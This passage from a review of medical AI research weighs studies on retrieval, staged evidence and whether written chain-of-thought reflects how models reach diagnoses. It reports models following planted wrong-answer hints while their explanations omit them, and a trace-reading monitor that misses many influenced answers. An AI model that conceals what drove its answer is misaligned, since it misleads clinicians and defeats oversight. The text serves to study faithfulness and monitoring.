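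A classifier looks for 18 abnormalities in the finished report, such as fluid around the lungs. Comparing its results with the correct labels gives a clinical F1 score. BLEU-4, a separate measure, counts how many short phrases the report shares with the radiologist's. The results for the 8-billion-parameter version on 2,987 scans were:

| Version | Clinical F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, without retrieval training | 0.455 | 0.205 |
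| AdaRAG-CT, retrieval off | 0.462 | 0.228 |
| AdaRAG-CT, random sentences | 0.462 | 0.249 |
| AdaRAG-CT, abnormal findings from the wrong organ | 0.462 | 0.249 |
| AdaRAG-CT, relevant sentences | 0.480 | 0.242 |

The model's clinical score was the same with irrelevant sentences as without retrieval, so the entire 0.018 gain from retrieval depended on relevant content. Without retrieval, the model still scored 0.007 higher than the base model, and this difference reflects its different training. By this calculation, relevant content accounts for about 72% of the total improvement of 0.025.

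The control is useful for interpreting the wording scores. Irrelevant sentences raised BLEU-4 from 0.228 to 0.249, slightly more than relevant sentences did. If the researchers had measured only wording, the irrelevant sentences would have seemed more helpful.

A gain of 0.018 is small, and the way Liang and colleagues chose their model may have inflated it. They saved several versions during training and reported the one with the best clinical F1 on the test scans. If they chose it with normal retrieval on, the choice favoured that condition over the controls. In this comparison, the frequency of retrieval also mattered more than its relevance. Inserting relevant text at fixed intervals gave scores from 0.453 to 0.494, and the most frequent insertion did worse than no retrieval.

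The retrieved sentences describe what radiologists saw in other patients, rather than medical knowledge in the usual sense, and many are stock phrases such as "No evidence of pleural effusion". Liang and colleagues think the sentences compensate for details that the model loses when it compresses the scan. A language model that diagnoses from a written case doesn't lose details this way, so a textbook passage could help it more or less than these sentences helped with scans.

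### Taking clues out of the case

Researchers can also test the importance of content by removing it. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, rewrote 40 rare cases so that each one gradually lost its most informative clues:

| Version | What the clinicians changed |
|---|---|
| Full case | Nothing |
| Level 0 | Removed the name of the diagnosis |
| Level 1 | Removed the strongest clue |
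| Level 2 | Removed or generalised the two strongest clues |
| Level 3 | Removed or generalised the main clues, including ages, timing and disease-specific findings where relevant |

The clinicians kept the text grammatical and preserved the general story. For the invented patient, they might change "small, dark haemorrhages under three fingernails" to "changes in the skin". The edited text still reads like a medical case and keeps much of its original length and vocabulary.

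GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5%, a loss of 25 cases in 40, as the case descriptions lost their distinctive findings. The drop is not surprising, since a doctor would also struggle with the vaguest version. It mainly confirms that the model was using those findings and did not depend only on the general story.

The full case includes the name of the diagnosis, so a model can score well on it by repeating that name. Level 0 is the fairer baseline for measuring the effect of the clues, because the name has already been removed.

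HuatuoGPT-o1, the medical reasoning model trained on worked solutions, did better on some cases after details were removed. Ajmal M. and colleagues report a best accuracy of 92.5% for it and suggest that long cases interfere with the model's use of its knowledge. But their figure takes the best result across the different versions, so it is too optimistic, just as the best result from several prompts would be.

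Their study also raises doubts about automated grading. The researchers took 142 outputs that human experts had scored as failures and had other models grade them, supplying the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini passed 68 of the 142, and HuatuoGPT-o1 passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score. The graders were given the reasoning as well as the answer, and fluent reasoning may have raised their scores. GPT-5.1 agreed closely with a clinician in the study by Lopez and colleagues, but that grading task was easier because it mostly involved finding particular items in a list.

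### All at once or in stages

No well-controlled experiment has measured the effect of giving a model the same medical knowledge in stages instead of all at once. Two studies offer some guidance, although they varied the delivery of the patient's findings rather than of medical knowledge.

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) is a benchmark of brain and spine imaging cases from a European teaching collection. In its standard test, a model reads a short history and asks for scans one at a time. The researchers also ran versions in which the model could request nothing, and they controlled what it saw. A second model graded the leading diagnosis from 0 to 3, and the score is the average grade divided by three. For five models on 191 cases, the average scores were:

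| What the model received | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|
| History only | 0.26 |
| History and all images at once | 0.42 |
| Images in stages, random order | 0.43 |
| Images in stages, physicians' preferred order | 0.44 |

Providing the images added 0.16 or more, while delivering them in stages added at most 0.02. Most of the gain from staging came from Qwen3.5-35B, which rose from 0.32 to 0.39 with the preferred order, and MedGemma 27B, which rose from 0.14 to 0.18. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.60 to 0.58, and the other two models hardly changed.

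Even Qwen's gain may have little to do with timing. In the staged versions, the model revised its list of four diagnoses after each set of images, so it made more calls and wrote more text. The random and preferred orders use the same number of stages, so comparing them avoids this problem. Their scores differed by 0.01, or about six of the 573 points available to each model.

The form in which the models received the findings mattered more than the order. In another version of the standard test, each scan came with an expert's written description. The models still had to choose which scans to request, but their average score rose from 0.39 to 0.58, so much of their difficulty was evidently in reading the images.

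In *XAI4LLM*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 predict whether patients were at high or low risk of heart disease, using a dataset of 920 patients. They compared sending each patient's measurements as a series of short messages with sending them as one description in a single prompt. With direct answering and no added knowledge, GPT-3.5 was right for 57.6% of patients with the series of messages and 66.0% with the single prompt.

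This difference cannot be attributed to timing because the format also changed. The short messages contained codes such as "Sex: 1" and "Chest Pain Type: 3", while the description was of a 54-year-old man with non-anginal chest pain. A model that cannot interpret the code 3 has less information. A test that isolated timing would send the same sentences in both versions, one by one in the first and all together in the second.

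The sample is also much smaller than 920, because Nazary and colleagues used most of the data to train conventional prediction programs. Their results for men and women are consistent with a test set of 92 patients, but the two scores for the single description without added knowledge (66.0% without CoT and 62.2% with it) do not match any whole number of correct answers out of 92.

### Knowledge that comes with a list of diseases

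In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) built a system that adds medical knowledge in stages. They took 511 hospital notes covering 25 disease categories and turned the diagnostic guidelines for each category into a tree. For example, the tree for acute coronary syndromes starts with a suspected case and branches towards particular kinds of heart attack and unstable angina, a form of severe chest pain.

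The model first reads the whole note and chooses a category. It then extracts the relevant findings and moves down the tree. At each branch, the system supplies the next possible diagnoses and their criteria, and the model picks one that the findings support and explains why. If no finding supports any of these diagnoses, the process stops.

Both of the study's knowledge conditions give the model the list of possible diagnoses. One provides the trees with only the diagnoses, and the other adds the criteria. Comparing the two would show what the criteria add, since the candidates are the same, although the criteria also make the prompt longer. Comparing either condition with a prompt that has no trees would not separate the benefit of the guidelines from the benefit of having fewer diagnoses to choose from.

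That list could help a lot. The 25 trees end in 65 final diagnoses, an average of 2.6 per category. If the notes were spread evenly over those diagnoses, a model that found the right category and then guessed among its diagnoses would be correct about 38% of the time. A control could supply the same trees with criteria from other diseases.

The way the notes were prepared also favours the guidelines. Physicians marked the evidence for each diagnosis using the same trees that the model receives. When a note lacked enough evidence, for instance because nobody had ordered a test, Wang and colleagues asked the physicians to add plausible findings. Real notes with missing tests would match the criteria less closely.

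### Reasoning and knowledge together

Nazary and colleagues also combined direct answering and CoT with and without added knowledge, which is the basic design for separating the two effects. The knowledge was a short list of the measurements that matter most for predicting heart disease, taken from one of four conventional programs. These are the accuracies for GPT-3.5:

| Program that supplied the list | Short messages, direct | Short messages, CoT | Description, direct | Description, CoT |
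|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 59.8% | 66.0% | 62.2% |
| Random forest | 62.0% | 57.6% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Neural network | 60.9% | 55.4% | 54.3% | 67.4% |
| XGBoost | 57.6% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| LightGBM | 60.9% | 60.9% | 50.0% | 60.9% |

Averaged over the four lists, the interaction between reasoning and knowledge is about +9 points with the description and −5 with the short messages. Samples of 92 patients are too small to draw firm conclusions from either figure, and the +9 depends on the two baseline scores that do not fit the sample.

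The lists all share a format, so they also act as rough length controls for one another. With the description and direct answering, GPT-3.5 scored 72.8% with the XGBoost list and 50.0% with the LightGBM list, a gap of 21 patients that is probably too large to be chance. Yet the two programs themselves did about equally well on the task, scoring 90.2% and 89.1%. GPT-3.5's answers seem to have depended on details of the lists that had little to do with how reliable the programs were.

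None of GPT-3.5's results comes close to those of the programs, and some are barely better than giving every patient the same answer. Calling every patient high-risk would have been right for 55.4% of them. Nazary and colleagues highlight a score of 0.921 on F3, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every sick patient. GPT-3.5 reached that score with the random forest list by calling 84 of the 92 patients high-risk, but calling all 92 high-risk would have scored 0.926.

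The rare-disease study of retrieval gives a steadier estimate. On its 845 clean notes, retrieval raised Llama 3.3's top-10 accuracy for the disease by 4.4 points with direct answering and by 4.2 points with CoT, an interaction of −0.2 points. Retrieval therefore helped about equally with and without CoT, although a true interaction of a few points remains possible.

Neither of these two studies included irrelevant text of the same length, so the gain from retrieval in the rare-disease study could include an effect of the longer prompt. Liang and colleagues did include such text, but they worked with scans and did not compare direct answering with CoT.

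## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its diagnosis?

Written reasoning can influence a model's diagnosis, but it does not reliably show what determined that diagnosis. In experiments, models have followed a planted suggestion and then given an explanation that never mentions it. Small open models have also kept reasoning about the original version of a question after researchers changed a detail. But the evidence does not establish that written reasoning in medicine has no effect on the answer.

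### Correct, causal or useful

Suppose a doctor has already written "probably endocarditis" in the notes of the invented man with fever and a new heart murmur. A model copies that diagnosis, then explains that the murmur and the haemorrhages under his nails point to an infected valve. The explanation leaves out the doctor's remark, which decided the answer. It is still medically correct, and it is useful because a reader can check each finding against the record.

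Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend on the stated reasons, the text should include every critical factor, and the reasoning should be sound. They are less strict about the last condition, since a model that reasons badly could still describe its reasoning accurately. In their sample of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the written reasoning to explain the model's decisions.

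Medical correctness is the easiest of these to measure. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the diagnoses and reasoning of ten models in 3,033 combinations of case and model, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. A model that picked the right disease first and then wrote a textbook justification would also score well on both, so the correlation does not rule out superficial pattern matching, although the study says it does. A grader who reads the text can check what it states but not why the model stated it, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. Finding out why requires changing something and observing the effect.

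### Thirty ways to edit a question or its reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report the largest medical experiment of this kind in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test. They made 30 kinds of edit, 13 to the question and 17 to the model's reasoning.

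Their main measure, the Chain-Decoupling Rate (CDR), uses three families of question edit. One changes the patient's age or sex, one negates a phrase (so "reports" becomes "does not report"), and one reverses a word for severity, such as "mild". The model then answers the edited question from scratch, and

CDR = edits that neither appear in the new reasoning nor change the answer / all edits tested.

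Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide in a MedMCQA question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed the treatment of the acute form and chose acetazolamide again. The case counts towards the CDR because the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer did not change.

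These are the results for the 11 open models, with 10,615 edited questions in total:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The CDR is therefore 72.9%. It was between 68% and 96% for nine of the models, 51% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and 26% for Meditron-7B, a medical model that often changed its answer without mentioning the edit. These figures come from a simple word-matching rule that checked whether the reasoning mentioned the edit. When a language model checked by meaning instead, the CDR was 74.3%.

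The right-hand column is stronger evidence that the reasoning does not record how the model decided. When an edit changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the edit about 85% of the time (16.6 out of 19.5). Some answers may have changed because the model is sensitive to wording in general, but a reader would usually have had no sign that the edited detail mattered.

### When the answer should stay the same

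Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither said the correct answer had clearly changed. Keeping the original answer was therefore usually acceptable, which makes a high CDR less worrying than if the edits had made the original answers wrong.

The 98.5% includes questions that at least one clinician found ambiguous. For 60.4%, both clinicians agreed that the answer had not changed. About a quarter of the sampled questions had an irrelevant sentence added, which was not meant to change the answer. One clinician rated 55% of the edits as medically valid and the other only 37%, so ignoring an edit may sometimes have been reasonable.

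The published rates imply that more than half of the edits used to calculate the CDR changed only the patient's age or sex. For the invented patient, such an edit might change his age from 42 to 75. Endocarditis would still be the best diagnosis, and a good explanation could discuss the murmur and the haemorrhages without mentioning his age. The CDR would count that explanation as decoupled. Knowing how often the models mentioned the age before the edit would help.

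Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can take a new detail into account without restating it. They reply that their other two tests, which damage or remove the reasoning, do not depend on what the text mentions.

In the mountain sickness example, the model also reasoned about the wrong condition. It discussed acute mountain sickness, but the question was about chronic mountain sickness, a different disease in which people who live at high altitude produce too many red blood cells. Doctors have used acetazolamide for the chronic form too, so the answer may still be the best of the four. Even so, reasoning about the acute form leads naturally to acetazolamide and could well have caused the model to choose it. The CDR tests whether the reasoning follows the question, but it doesn't test whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

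### Damaging or removing the reasoning

The second test addresses that link. The researchers removed the final answer from each model's original reasoning, damaged the remaining text and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across all 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points.

Most of the edits to the reasoning were mild. They deleted one step, swapped two neighbouring steps, cut the text short, added a filler sentence such as "Observe that the question uses standard notation", or changed a number by up to seven. The rule for changing numbers would also match the "2" in "Step 2", so some of those edits may have changed only a step's label. None of these edits added an argument for a different diagnosis.

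The question also stayed intact, so the model could work out the missing part again. Similarly, a student who loses one line of a calculation can often restore it from the lines above, but this does not mean the line was unnecessary.

Stable accuracy can also hide many changed answers, because a model may correct some errors while making new ones. The rates at which individual answers changed show this for the seven models with complete data:

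| Model | Filler added | One step deleted | Reasoning cut short | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 5% | 17% | −1.2 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3% | 6% | 11% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 15% | 20% | 0.0 |
| Med42-8B | 5% | 12% | 23% | +0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 22% | 30% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 14% | 26% | −0.7 |
| Meditron-7B | 40% | 43% | 53% | −3.2 |

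The last column averages the results for five kinds of damage. Adding filler is a rough control because it disturbs the text without removing anything. Qwen2.5-14B changed 1% of its answers after filler was added and 17% after losing part of its reasoning, so at least some answers depended on the missing text. For Llama-3.1-8B, deleting a step had no more effect than adding filler.

The third test compared CoT with direct answering. Across nine open models, the median effect of CoT on accuracy was −0.4 points, which fits the small or absent gains in most earlier comparisons. But equal accuracy is weak evidence that the reasoning has no influence, because a model could work through every step and still reach the answer it would have given directly. The average effect was −4.1 points, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1. Asking for the reasoning must have changed many answers to lower accuracy that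 much.

### How far the result extends

The open models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, but Xu and colleagues report that the pattern held across the sizes they tested and in two models trained to reason. They also tested two models with two other prompts, one of which required the answer to follow from the written steps, and saw almost no change in how edits affected the answers.

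For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers stored only the answers to the edited questions, so the CDR is unknown. Damaging these models' reasoning changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Xu and colleagues say this is consistent with decoupling, but it is equally consistent with strong models repairing a damaged explanation. They caution against concluding that these models' reasoning never affects their answers.

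The paper also defines "decorative" narrowly, as reasoning that does not cause the final answer. Such reasoning could still describe the decision accurately and help a reader check the answer. The title's claim is therefore weaker than it sounds, and the tests still do not fully establish it. They show more clearly that small models often leave out details a reader would expect them to consider.

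### Changing the reasoning's conclusion

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested the link between reasoning and answer with more decisive edits. Two small models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, answered questions about medical images. The researchers changed one clinical detail in each model's reasoning so that the reasoning supported a different answer, for example by changing an enlarged heart to a normal one. They then made the model answer immediately, without reasoning again.

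LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the edited reasoning in 73.5% of 479 cases, and MedGemma did so in 61.6% of 406. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical facts changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's. The reasoning text can therefore determine the answer, even when the image contradicts it.

The result depends on how the model receives the text and which detail is edited. When the same edited reasoning appeared in the prompt as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases. Edits that swapped left and right succeeded in only 17% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 47% for MedGemma, which is a concern because confusing left and right can lead to treatment on the wrong side.

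These were mostly yes/no questions, and the explanations averaged 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. Editing such a short text often means stating the new answer almost directly. A long differential diagnosis gives the model more chances to detect a contradiction and recover. In tests on general questions, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often settled on an answer internally before the text reached it, but kept writing reasoning.

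### Removing the evidence a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three closed models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 licensing-exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a marker for redacted text and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer.

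They conclude that most of the stated steps did not cause the answers. But the experiment removed evidence from the question, not steps from the reasoning, and exam questions usually contain several clues to the same disease. In the published example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which suggest Chediak–Higashi syndrome. Removing the words "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the other two clues, and the next sentence of the question still mentions his repeated hospital stays for infections. A doctor who had relied on all three clues would give the same answer.

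Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but this compares percentages of groups of very different sizes. For GPT-5, removals spoiled 5% of the answers on the 92 questions it had answered correctly and repaired 31% on the eight it had answered wrongly, which amounts to about 4.6 questions lost and 2.5 gained. Accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for GPT-5 and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. Claude's accuracy fell by one point according to the study's text, but from 86% to 78% according to its results table, which fits the published rates of spoiled and repaired answers.

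A finer measure compares how much each fact influences the answer with how often the explanations cite it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) did this for 30 licensing-exam questions, removing one fact at a time and collecting 50 answers per question. The correlation between influence and citation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error.

One question was about a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less influence. A reader could therefore have confirmed every fact in the explanations without learning which fact influenced the answer most.

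### Planted hints

Afolabi and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a line added to the question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", when B was wrong:

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Followed the hint | Explanation mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

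The hint changed most of the answers, so there is little doubt about its influence, and the explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini concealed it. Claude was more open but no harder to mislead, following the hint about 80% of the time whether it mentioned it or not. (A different kind of cue, placing the correct answer at B in three worked examples, had almost no effect on any model.)

The explanations may have left things out partly because they were only two to four sentences long. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can omit a hint and still describe part of the real reasoning. They sampled many explanations from each model on general-knowledge questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 explanations from a small Gemma model mentioned it. Extra samples made little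 difference when the hint was hidden in formatting. Whatever the cause, an omission still matters to a doctor who sees only one explanation.

Five physicians also rated the three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. On a scale from 1 to 5, logical consistency was nearly the same for all three, at 4.10 for GPT-5, 4.06 for Claude and 4.02 for Gemini. Medical accuracy varied more, at 4.03, 3.65 and 3.49. The physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of ratings for every model.

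These ratings show that a reply can seem logical without being equally accurate. But the physicians rated advice to patients, not the explanations from the redaction and hint tests, so we can't infer from the ratings whether they would have noticed a planted hint.

### Using written reasoning as a safety check

How much a safety check can detect depends on whether it reads a reasoning model's visible reply or its trace, the text the model writes before that reply. The companies behind leading closed models usually withhold the full trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared the two texts in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added either a false clinical claim or a bare statement of the wrong answer to 8,627 medical questions, and tested GPT-5.4 and two open reasoning models.

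The bare statement misled all three models more often than the false claim did. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested answer 49% of the time after the statement and 21% after the false claim. In a subset of 1,153 questions, the open models' traces mentioned the misleading text in 81% to 98% of cases. But the visible replies left out the bare statement in 73% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, and most of these replies gave the suggested wrong answer.

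Misleading text can also affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned there. The researchers took 40 traces in which the smaller open model reached the planted answer without mentioning the misleading text. They moved the opening part of each trace to a copy of the question without that text and had the model finish it. The more of the trace they moved, the more likely the planted answer became. This is further evidence that written reasoning can cause an answer. It also shows why searching a trace for a suspicious remark is not enough to rule out this influence.

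Linzmayer and Elhadad then had a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, flag answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of uninfluenced answers. When given the larger open model's trace, it caught 46% of the influenced answers, or 78% after the researchers described what to look for. With only a visible reply, it never caught more than 32%. The 78% figure is probably too high, because the researchers based their description on the same data.

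In a hospital, false alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose misleading notes affected 50 of 1,000 diagnoses. At the 78% rate, the check would catch 39 of them and wrongly flag about 48 others. At the 32% rate, it would catch 16 and still wrongly flag about 48.

Written reasoning is still useful for finding visible mistakes. A reader who compared Llama's answer with the edited question would see that the answer discussed the wrong form of mountain sickness. Savage and colleagues found false logic more often in explanations of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses than in explanations of its correct ones. Readers need the patient's record and medical knowledge to make such checks, but the text does not have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its decision.

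An explanation without visible mistakes gives much less assurance that nothing improper influenced the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use CoT for communication and monitoring, but verifying any claim that it explains the model. For the man with the murmur, one could run the case several times with the doctor's remark about endocarditis and several times without it. If the model names endocarditis much less often without the remark, the remark influenced the diagnosis, even if no explanation mentions it.

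## Do doctors diagnose better when they see the model's reasoning?

Doctors may spot mistakes in a model's written reasoning even when that reasoning is unfaithful. In one randomised trial, radiologists were more accurate when they saw step-by-step reasoning, but some of that gain probably came from better advice. Studies that kept the advice the same have found little or no further benefit from seeing the reasons.

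### A trial with 101 radiologists

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups in late 2025. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from the NEJM's *Image Challenge*, a published quiz. Each case had a short history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis without a list of options. Three groups also saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, including any errors.

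| Advice | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Average length | Gain over no advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | 63 words | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis, five diseases | 30 | 65% top-1, 80% top-5 | 209 words | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 189 words | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

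Step-by-step reasoning also beat the plain answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the differential by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when the model was wrong. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model support this only in part:

| Advice | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
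|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis (first disease) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer, so the reasoning did not noticeably help them reject errors. It looks protective only when compared with the differential diagnosis, which misled them far more often. In three of the seven cases where the differential listed the wrong disease first, the correct one was second.

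Errors in the reasoning also had little effect. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses more than 90% of the time, whether or not the explanation was correct. If they had been checking each step closely, a flawed explanation might have made them more hesitant.

### Better advice or a better explanation?

The prompt that produced the reasoning also changed the model's diagnoses. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly (80%) when it reasoned step by step and 15 (75%) when it gave a plain answer.

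The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. They fit whole numbers of cases, which makes it possible to work out that radiologists followed about 92.4% of the correct diagnoses with reasoning and 88.9% of those with a plain answer. The share of all answers in which a radiologist followed correct advice was therefore

0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9% with reasoning, and 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7% with a plain answer.

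The difference is 7.2 points, as large as the whole gap between the two groups. About 4.4 points come from the model's one extra correct diagnosis, and the rest from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often. Better detection of errors therefore explains none of the gap.

Spitzer and colleagues made several adjustments, but only two deal with the quality of the advice:

- **Radiologists' background.** After adjustment for experience, IT skills and similar factors, the gain over no advice was 15.1 points. This addresses chance differences between the groups of radiologists, not differences in the advice.
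- **Time and length.** After adjustment for decision time and the length of the advice and answers, the gain fell to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1), against 2.1 for the plain answer. Plain answers and reasoning barely overlapped in length, which makes this adjustment unreliable, and it does not address the model's accuracy.
- **Correctness of the advice.** With the correctness of the diagnosis and explanation held constant, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a plain answer. This does address the problem, but it relies on a statistical model to compensate for different advice on only 20 cases.
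- **Matched cases.** The most direct check kept only cases in which the correctness of the diagnosis and explanation was the same in every format. Accuracy was 77.6% without advice, 89.6% with a plain answer, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the differential. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

The percentages suggest there were only eight matched cases, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of a few percentage points. Accuracy was also so high that the model was almost certainly right in all eight, leaving the radiologists no wrong diagnoses to catch.

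The trial is good evidence that this step-by-step prompt produced more useful advice than the other two. To test whether reading the reasoning helped, researchers could show the diagnoses from the step-by-step prompt to one group with the reasoning and to another without it.

### Adding the reasoning after the diagnosis

A smaller study came close to that design. In October 2025, Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, first tested seven models on 158 unpublished hospital records covering nine rare blood diseases. The reasoning model o1-preview did best, listing the correct disease among its first ten diagnoses in 70.3% of cases. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came second, though the models differ in more than reasoning.

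Next, 28 doctors, from recent trainees to senior blood specialists, diagnosed five cases each. They gave one diagnosis unaided, a second after seeing ChatGPT-o1's list of ten diseases, and a third after seeing its analysis and reasoning. The list significantly improved their scores. The reasoning raised them slightly further, but not significantly, so most of the benefit came from the list. The less experienced doctors improved most, while the specialists, who had started with high scores, did not improve significantly.

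When the correct disease was missing from the model's output, which Yu and colleagues call a biased response, doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of this were 46 times as high as when the output included the disease, and 54 times as high after doctors had also read the reasoning. The intervals are very wide (6 to 5,868 and 7 to 6,921), so the two figures do not differ meaningfully. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning could not make up for a wrong output.

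That doesn't necessarily mean the model misled the doctors. A list without the correct disease offers little help, and the measure combines answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse. The reasoning also always came last, after the doctors had already answered twice. A separate group that saw the list and the reasoning together might have used the reasoning more.

### Different explanations for the same advice

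The clearest test held the advice fixed and randomised the explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care doctors name skin diseases from photographs and 623 members of the public tell melanoma from a harmless mole. The advice was an image classifier's prediction, shown alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

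The design also separates usefulness from faithfulness. GPT-4V was explaining another program's prediction, so its reasons could not have caused the diagnosis.

The doctors' top-1 accuracy was only 11.5% without help, and the classifier's advice raised it by an average of 21.5 points. Doctors who saw only the prediction gained the most, about 26 points. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News, 2026) reports that written explanations helped doctors least of the four formats. The doctors did not lose accuracy when the advice was wrong, so the explanations seem to have done little harm but added no benefit.

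Members of the public responded differently:

| Format | Change when the advice was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The overall gain depends on the classifier being right in ten of every twelve cases. If its accuracy is *a* and the other effects stay the same, the written explanation beats the prediction alone only when

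4.8*a* > 6.5(1 − *a*),

which requires an accuracy above about 58%. For a less reliable system, the explanation would do more harm than good.

In an earlier trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure after receiving deliberately biased advice. This advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, a result cited in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when explanations were added. Those explanations highlighted parts of an image, so doctors had no argument to check.

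### How unfaithful reasoning can expose an error

Suppose a model diagnoses the invented man with acute rheumatic fever and explains that this fits his fever and new heart murmur, but doesn't mention the haemorrhages under his nails. A doctor who has just seen them may notice that rheumatic fever doesn't account for them, and think of endocarditis. The explanation can help the doctor in this way even if the model chose rheumatic fever for a different reason.

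Seeing the model's reasoning can help doctors catch wrong diagnoses if the reasoning behind them has more visible flaws than the reasoning behind correct ones, as Savage and colleagues found for GPT-4. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes clinicians in kidney care and obstetrics who spotted errors immediately once they could see a system's reasons. One nurse suspected that the system gave too much weight to uric acid.

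The reader still has to notice the flaw, and omissions are easy to miss. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read a model's explanation of a moral judgement, sometimes with a planted error. Readers reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. The missing haemorrhages would be an omission, although a doctor who knows the patient should be better able to notice them than these readers were.

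### How fluent reasoning can make a wrong answer convincing

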